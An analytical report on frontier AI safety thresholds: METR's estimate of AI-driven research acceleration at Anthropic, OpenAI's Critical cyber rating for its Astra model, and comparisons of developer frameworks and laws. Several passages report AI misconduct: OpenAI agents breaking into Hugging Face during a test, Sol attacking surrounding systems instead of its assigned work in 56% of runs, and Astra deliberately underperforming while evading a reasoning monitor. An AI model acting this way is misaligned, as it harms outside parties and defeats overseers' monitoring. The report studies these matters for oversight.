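From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

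Anthropic had published lower figures. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold, while METR calculated 1.97 from the report's private version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

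Other indicators describe how much of the work AI does. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* pointed out that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

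| Indicator | Date | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in the risk report | July 2026 | Less than 2 times in public, 1.97 from private figures | Anthropic, with a recalculation by METR |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Acceleration in the Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic |
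| Index growth, Anthropic's models | October 2026 | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Index growth, all developers' models | October 2026 | 1.4 times | METR |
| Productivity with the best internal model | October 2026 | About 12 times | Anthropic's employees, by their own estimate |

All of these point to faster research, but they disagree greatly about how much faster. Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Suppose researchers on a 24-week project spend 12 weeks writing code and analysing results and 12 weeks waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first part twelve times as fast, the project still takes 13 weeks, a speedup of 1.85 times. So employees could be right about a twelvefold gain on their own tasks even if the company's progress had not quite doubled. METR nevertheless treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their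 answers.

Shares of work are even harder to turn into a rate of progress. AI could take over the easiest quarter of research tasks and barely change the rate if the hard tasks were what was limiting progress. The share of a company's code that AI writes has the same weakness, and it can't rise past 100% however much the models improve.

The index is closer to what Anthropic's definition requires, but its result depends on choices the definition leaves open. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers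 tasks with easily checked answers.

The uneven steps of a capability index do little harm when a tier only requires a ranking, but they matter when a threshold is based on doubling. If the best model scores 100, 110 and 130 in successive years, the annual gain has doubled. On an equally good scale, the same models might score 100, 110 and 120, which shows no acceleration.

Anthropic also has to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate was 1.0 and the new one is 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI would have been 1.18. Progress would then be 1.9 times the old rate but only 1.6 times the rate without AI, so both comparisons in the July definition would fall short of two. At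 the top of METR's interval, where the new rate is 2.8, both exceed two. This calculation assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025, and the 80% is very uncertain.

Such figures left room for informed people to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' later report and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

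Few outsiders can settle the matter. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions mean that a second team could not repeat the assessment without the same access.

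Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came to believe in late November that public models' abilities in AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

### Whether anything changes at twofold

There may be a real boundary near a doubling, even though two is a round number. Anthropic's definition also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, which happens only if the amount of research a company can do grows faster than the amount each new improvement takes. Suppose each year's models let a company do 1.5 times as much research as the year before, but the next improvement takes 1.3 times as much research to find. Progress then speeds up by about 15% a year. If the next improvement takes 1.7 times as much, progress slows by about 12% a year.

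Progress switches from slowing down to speeding up when the two effects are equal, which can happen at any pace. One company could be progressing at 1.5 times its old rate and still be accelerating, while another could be at three times its old rate and about to slow down. A doubling of the rate is therefore a warning sign of self-reinforcing progress rather than the point where it begins.

To find that point, researchers would need to know how quickly ideas, data and chips begin to limit progress. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and wasn't confident. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so the public has the least information about the part of the definition that comes closest to describing a natural break.

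### A threshold met by forecast

In early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a filing in which the company expected it might soon meet the threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a new version of the filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

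In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. As Zinner explains, both statements can be true. Since April, the definition has covered a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, so the company can meet it before any existing model does.

Allowing this is reasonable because benchmark scores show how productive research was months earlier, when the company was developing the models. If progress is accelerating, a company that waits for the scores will strengthen its safeguards too late. But a forecast is much harder for an outsider to check than a test result. The filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but the redactions prevented it from discussing them.

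Unlike the precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4, this was a positive finding, but it concerned models that didn't yet exist.

It is also unclear which duties now apply. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports if they cover "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross this threshold. If the company's pace has crossed it but none of its current models has, this requirement may not apply yet. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

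### Refining a concept and moving the line

Scientists often change a definition as they learn more about what they are measuring, as Regnault did when he switched from mercury to air thermometers. Anthropic's April revision was a similar improvement. It removed an ambiguity between progress and productivity, and the company published the old wording along with its reason for the change.

The July revision is harder to judge. Anthropic described the exact case it wanted to exclude, so anyone can still apply the April test. But the revision could only make a doubling harder to establish, because it kept the April comparison and added another. It also required further acceleration to seem likely, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" lead to it. The new wording took effect on 8 July, one week before the date by which METR thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold.

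The timing doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to avoid crossing the threshold, and the change may have made no practical difference. METR's central estimates put progress at 1.6 times the rate without AI and 1.9 times the old rate. The April comparison was the harder one to meet, and Anthropic would have stayed below the threshold on that comparison even without the new condition.

The February revision looks much more like moving the threshold. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold when its models were close to it and kept the more distant one, rather than finding a better description of the same ability. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped a promise attached to the lower threshold, to present an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument of this kind. thezvi complains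 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic has a partial defence. It had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it didn't rely only on its judgment that the models were below the threshold. It also argued that burdensome duties gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. The events of November fit this argument, since Anthropic declared the threshold met once the duties were lighter, but they don't show that the lighter duties are sufficient.

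The comparison with science fails because of these duties. Nobody had promised to act when Regnault's thermometer reached a certain temperature, so he could change his standard without breaking a promise. A safety threshold is partly a promise, and a company can improve the definition while weakening the promise. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering another update, meant to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. If Anthropic changes the threshold again, it could publish its assessment under both the July wording and the new one, so outsiders could see whether the models or the definition had changed.

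## OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyber capability

A threshold for hacking ability should be easier to apply than one for the pace of research, because testers can check whether an attack on a computer works. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability is such a threshold, and the company announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached it. But the definition also includes words such as "many" and "hardened", and no test can determine how many systems count as "many".

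### From four levels to two

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a version that keeps only High and Critical. OpenAI said the two lower levels had played no operational part in its work.

A move from low to medium used to give outsiders early warning that a model was getting closer to a dangerous ability. Now a model just short of High is classed the same as one that can barely write a program. OpenAI's reason for dropping the lower levels is a good one as far as its own decisions go, but people who see only the label no longer get that warning, though anyone who reads the system cards can still follow the test scores.

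OpenAI assigns separate levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. Using separate levels avoids the problem Anthropic had when it tried to fit different abilities into one numbered level.

### More of an old danger or a new one

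In general, a High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to such harm "with no ready precedent". If this distinction holds, the two levels differ in kind.

The cyber definitions give little support to the idea that High and Critical differ in kind. A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* lists developing these exploits among the abilities that make a model High. The Critical definition is also about developing them, but for many well-defended systems and without human help. A model can therefore go from High to Critical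 by doing the same thing to more and harder targets with less help.

OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track blur the distinction further. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it with existing tools, but a change in its scale, its cost or the kind of person causing it is enough to qualify. By that standard, a High model that makes familiar attacks much cheaper has already created a new harm.

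A difference of degree can still have abrupt consequences. Suppose the people who maintain a widely used program can fix 50 serious flaws a month. If attackers' models find 20 or 45 a month, the maintainers keep up. If the models find 60, ten flaws a month go unfixed, and after a year attackers have 120 to choose from. The rise from 45 to 60 is smaller than the rise from 20 to 45, but it does far more damage. The boundary depends on how fast the maintainers work. If they use AI to fix 100 flaws a month, the boundary moves from 50 to 100, and they can keep up with the models that find 60.

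### Reading the definition

Under the framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Given suitable tools, it can find zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into functional exploits "of all severity levels", all without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

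Tests can settle some parts of this, but others need judgment.

| Wording | What a test can show | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Functional zero-day exploits | Whether the attack works and whether the makers knew of the flaw | Very little |
| All severity levels | How serious each flaw is on the makers' own scale | Whether one flaw of the gravest kind is enough |
| Many | How many of the tested systems the model broke into | What number or share counts as many |
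| Hardened | Which protections were running | Which protections a target must have |
| Critical systems | Where people use the software | Whether a web browser counts |
| Without human intervention | How often a person stepped in | Whether choosing the target or restarting a stalled run counts |
| Novel strategies | Whether published attacks include the same steps | How different a strategy has to be |

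Suppose testers try a model on 40 hardened systems and it breaks into six. That is only 15%, but if the six include the most popular browser and operating system, an attacker could reach a large share of the world's computers. One assessor might count systems and another users, so they could disagree about whether the model meets the "many" standard from the same results. As with "significant help", more testing wouldn't resolve this. The framework also explains the danger of Critical models by describing exploits "for all software", which is far more than "many".

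When OpenAI announced the designation, it repeated the formal definition but also gave a looser summary. In the summary, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a hint at one step in ten would fit the summary but arguably not the definition. The summary also leaves out the requirement that the systems be critical.

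### Who decides, and on what record

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews a report on each model's capabilities. OpenAI sets pass marks for the automated tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds". The group can also ask for further evidence, such as expert assessments, and bases its judgment on all the evidence available, so a score above the pass mark doesn't by itself determine a model's level.

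The group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without them, though the board can reverse those decisions. Outside specialists may review the evidence if OpenAI asks. OpenAI publishes its results and reasoning for major releases but can redact or summarise them, so outsiders can examine the argument more easily than they can repeat the assessment.

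Astra's results in biology show that a test with a numerical pass mark still leaves much room for judgment. Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On one of those three, it scored 63%, below the pass mark of 80%, and passed only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Counting refusals this way is sensible because it avoids underestimating a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions, but an assessor who gave no credit for refusals would have recorded a failure.

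OpenAI's announcement of the Critical designation for cyber capability reports how well Astra did but gives no comparable pass mark, so readers can't tell what result would have left Astra at High.

### From a precaution to a finding

OpenAI first used the High level for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, for a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI, its models' scores on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, so the company planned as though each new model could reach High.

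OpenAI was still using cautious language five months after GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "treating" all three models in the family as High, from the flagship, Sol, to the cheapest, Luna. The label covered models of quite different strength, and it didn't determine the protections by itself, since each model received safeguards adapted to its own abilities.

OpenAI was at first similarly uncertain about Astra. On 7 August, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts, it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The results it published then and in the system card two days later can be compared with the definition.

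| Test | Result | Bearing on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser | 100% | Skill at exploiting flaws, but not at finding them |
| 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | Much higher success rate than Sol, and two zero-days found along the way | Zero-days, in one component |
| Expert-led test on a hardened browser | A working attack built on unknown flaws | Zero-days in a hardened system |
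| Expert-led test on a hardened operating system | Full control, starting from an ordinary user's account | Exploits in another hardened system |

The perfect score is the least informative of these results. OpenAI suspects it is too high because Astra may have seen old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but got full marks for exploiting a different one it recalled. The scoring is also generous, because one complete success in five attempts earns full marks. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would earn full marks on about 83% of tasks (1 − 0.7^5).

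OpenAI made the second test to reduce this problem, since Astra couldn't have learned about the newer flaws in training. That test and the two expert-led tests are good evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in hardened systems. The evidence that it can do so in "many" such systems is weaker, because these examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't describe how much the experts helped during the tests, which matters for judging whether Astra can do this "without human intervention".

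### What an outside tester found

OpenAI also gave Astra to Irregular, a security company, which tested it on a wider range of targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on 226 challenges that use real software and hardware without any planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
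| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device, which strengthens the case that the "many" condition is met. But Irregular had switched off a major protection in the browser, so that result alone doesn't show that Astra could defeat a browser in its normal state.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Both can be true, because the two companies used different targets and may have set them up differently, and "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened". Irregular doesn't say whether Astra belongs at Critical, but an assessor who had only its results, and who took "hardened"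 to mean fully hardened, could reasonably have left Astra at High.

In the table, Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, and Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose from easy to hard. Irregular's labels may predict well what people find difficult, but below Elite they don't rank the challenges by difficulty for these models.

### Why a positive finding is sturdier

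Astra's designation is in one respect stronger than a rule-out argument, because a working exploit is hard to fake, whereas a model might deliberately fail a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

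Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it deliberately underperforms on its own initiative. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did so. This limitation affects claims about what Astra can't do, such as the finding that it is below Critical in biology, but not the cybersecurity finding, because deliberate failure could only have made Astra look weaker than it is.

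### Whether there is a break near the line

Comparing Astra and Sol can't show whether ability rose suddenly or steadily, because they are only two models and OpenAI may have built intermediate versions that it never released. Measurements across a longer series of models are more useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced these up to May 2026, including time horizons for cyber tasks and completion rates on a simulated 32-step attack.

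Counting only complete attacks can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, as with a ten-step task. The table's figures are calculated by assuming that a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps and that one failure ends the attempt.

| Chance of completing each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
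| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

As reliability rises from 90% to 98%, the average number of steps less than triples, but complete attacks become about fifteen times as common.

The institute's test of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 suggests a general rise in hacking ability rather than a sudden change in one model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* treats the result as further evidence that several developers' models may be getting better at hacking at about the same time. If broader gains in reasoning and programming are the cause, hacking ability would rise even when nobody trained for it. But the measurements ended about three months before OpenAI's first statement about Astra, so they cover the rise toward the Critical level, not what happened once it was reached.

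Later results from OpenAI don't show a clear break either. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model that it rated Critical. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), it scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting particular flaws, about 1.5 times the 32.1% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was rated High. On flaws in Linux, the operating system behind most servers, it produced 948 working exploits, 5.7 times the 166 produced by Sol, another earlier model. The size of the increase depends heavily on the test and the earlier model used for comparison, and OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself.

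If Irregular's results contain a natural boundary, it may lie above Astra, because neither Sol nor Astra solved an Elite challenge or defeated a fully hardened target.

### What the designation changed

At High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This follows fairly naturally from the definition of Critical, because a model that can break into hardened systems might break into its developer's own systems or escape its test environment.

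The changes of August 2026 are hard to attribute to the level alone. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting rules. OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to all other tool use by Astra. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

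The strictest isolation from the internet and other systems applied to Astra and to all other cybersecurity work, whatever the model's level, so only part of the new protection depended on the possibility that Astra was Critical.

The Hugging Face incident also shows a limit of the tier. A model's level describes its capability, but the danger of an unauthorised attack also depends on how the model tends to behave. The agents that attacked a real company were running on a model not designated Critical, since Astra was the first to reach that level and wasn't involved. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Sol, the model in the lower tier, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures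 doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

The duty to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards had less effect than its wording suggests. In August the company held back its largest planned training run and paused work that didn't meet the new controls, but continued smaller-scale training. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical. It announced at the same time as the designation that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so a halt would no longer have served any purpose.

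This is consistent with the rule, which requires a halt only until the safeguards exist. But the 2025 framework gave examples of safeguards only for High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, calls even the High standard "super vague" because it doesn't make clear how much assurance would be enough. For Critical, OpenAI itself wrote the standard, built the safeguards and judged them sufficient within a few weeks. A reader could accept that Astra was Critical and still disagree that it was ready for release.

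### Access to Critical models

OpenAI released Astra widely, with filters that block advanced hacking requests, and at first limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI already had a similar arrangement for models at High. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two access programmes for defenders. Daybreak Blue offered Sol without its system-level cyber filters, and Daybreak Red offered the more specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's tests while still at High, according to Jungco's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (2026).

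OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. It checks their identity and eligibility, restricts what they may do, and requires them to connect from approved internet addresses. It imposes these controls because the model could be misused. Vetted access also has a clear benefit, since the model helped researchers find 81 serious flaws in Firefox that Mozilla could then fix.

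The difference in access between the tiers may not last. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, became available to all Daybreak Red customers on the same day. It also reports that OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical, to all approved customers in that programme over the following weeks. If OpenAI does this, approved customers will be able to use models at both levels.

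### The unfinished revision

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI still designated Astra under the 2025 definition, and no revised framework appears to have been public when it rated GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, so the company has more than one scale.

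Some of the newer rules depend less on levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Frontier models have no live internet access during training. At each stage, OpenAI decides whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

Such a decision can also distinguish between models at the same level. Critical is the highest level, so a stronger successor to Astra would have the same cyber rating. But OpenAI held back one such successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

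## Whether the tiers agree with one another and coordinate developers and regulators

OpenAI's levels would be more useful as a convention if other developers used them too, because regulators and customers could then compare models from different companies. On Lewis's account, people share a convention only if they follow the same rule and expect one another to do so. Most large AI developers have published rules for dangerous models, but the rules differ so much that one company could put a model in its top tier while another had no tier for it.

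### One model under four frameworks

Suppose a company builds a model that can find unknown flaws in a dozen popular, well-protected programs and turn them into working attacks without human help. The model is poor at biology and does not noticeably speed up AI research. The company plans to keep it on its own servers, behind filters that block most hacking requests.

The table shows where the model would fall under Anthropic's policy (July 2026) and the frameworks of OpenAI (April 2025), Google DeepMind (September 2025) and Meta (February 2025).

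| Framework | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold for hacking | Include the model in a regular risk report |
| OpenAI | Critical | Have adequate safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind | Probably reaches the only level for cyberattacks | Protect the model from theft, and show before general release that the remaining risk is acceptable |
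| Meta | Critical, High or Moderate, depending partly on the planned release | Anything from stopping development to releasing the model with safeguards |

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for AI systems that could sabotage important work. A model that is excellent at hacking could fall below all four. It might cross the sabotage threshold if the company relied on it heavily, but that would depend on how much access Anthropic gave it as well as on its skill.

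Google DeepMind's level depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Assessors would have to estimate that harm, whereas under OpenAI's definition they could start by counting the systems the model had broken into.

Meta's framework rates a model "Critical" only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and the company can't reduce the risk under its planned form of release. One such scenario is the automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them. A model's tier could therefore depend on which company released first, because a new hacking model might not uniquely enable anything if a competitor already sold an equally good one.

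The four companies could accept the same test results and still reach these different verdicts. A simple formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but no formula converts OpenAI's "Critical" into Meta's, because OpenAI's depends only on what the model can do and Meta's does not.

Anthropic and OpenAI treat hacking more similarly than their tiers suggest. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives security professionals. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

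These tiers sort users, and they make a large difference. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten hacking challenges. The model completed none of the 50 attempts with the filters set for ordinary users, 4 with Defense Access, and 34 with Red Team Access. OpenAI also combines filters for the public with vetted access, so the two companies have arrived at similar safeguards, although only OpenAI has a hacking tier for models.

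### Scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk, produced a broader comparison. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria they adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasoning.

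Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version of its policy that predates the February 2026 rewrite. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
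| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

If some companies were stricter than others on every criterion, the strictest company's score would equal the combined score. Anthropic scored 20 points lower, so companies with lower overall scores must have had better rules on some criteria. Developers therefore differ in what they are strict about, and raising the weaker frameworks to Anthropic's standard would not be enough to make them agree.

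All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers, which suggests that even a complete set of tiers for biology and hacking might miss an important threat.

Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies promised only to "consider" important steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. An outsider who knew a model's test results often couldn't predict how the company would respond to them.

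The scores measure what companies put in writing, so they would underrate a careful company with a vague document and could overrate a careless one that copied good promises. The criteria also reflect SaferAI's view of good risk management, since one of the paper's authors, Siméon Campos, led the work they come from. But readers can check individual scores against the published quotations, and the finding that the documents lack measurable limits on risk would be hard to attribute to SaferAI's preferences.

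### What the law adds

Governments first encouraged developers to define their own thresholds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar promises later that year.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Under the code's second draft, they would have defined risk tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Under the final code, from July 2025, each company defines its own measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached, or uses other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers therefore have a common form, but each company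 decides where one ends and the next begins.

California's SB 53 works similarly. Large developers must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks.

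California law gives developers a common definition of catastrophic harm, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths. Anthropic's policy doesn't adopt any statutory definition.

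Both companies deal with the difference by keeping separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code, but it still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy, so comparing just these two companies means reading four documents.

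The law mainly adds a penalty for breaking a published promise. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty makes a precise promise more credible but also riskier to make. One company might promise extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a biology test, while another promises "appropriate" safeguards for capable models. If both released a model that scored 65% without extra safeguards, only the first would clearly have broken its promise.

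### What Anthropic's thresholds coordinated

Anthropic hoped that its policy would encourage competitors to adopt similar ones, and in its February 2026 review it reported that this had happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also introduced filters against biological weapons like those Anthropic had developed for ASL-3, partly because its own policy required them. However, Anthropic also reported that its thresholds had produced much less agreement about the risks than it had hoped.

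Some of this might have happened anyway, since governments were also pressing for frameworks, and the companies that made the Seoul promise had to publish theirs by the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies adopted the same type of document, in which a company says what it will do if a model has a certain capability, but they did not adopt Anthropic's particular thresholds.

The policy seems to have coordinated people best inside Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, says the ASL-3 filters depended on many teams with different managers and priorities. Some had to build the filters, others to fit them into the company's products, and others to handle complaints and requests for exemptions. Because the company had publicly committed to the goal, each team had a reason to do its part and to expect the others to do theirs.

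The label worked less well for computer security. Some employees thought ASL-3 security had to stop colleagues with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it only had to stop less capable attackers. Karnofsky believes the lower standard was probably achievable without some of the new controls and the higher one was unrealistic in the time available. If people at one company disagreed this much about what the tier required, outsiders were unlikely to agree.

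Anthropic blames the lack of wider agreement partly on uncertain test results and partly on a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections it envisaged for later levels may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND has said that security against the most capable state attackers is currently impossible and will likely require government help.

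### The pause commitment and pressure on assessors

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

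Another of Karnofsky's reasons concerns honesty. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

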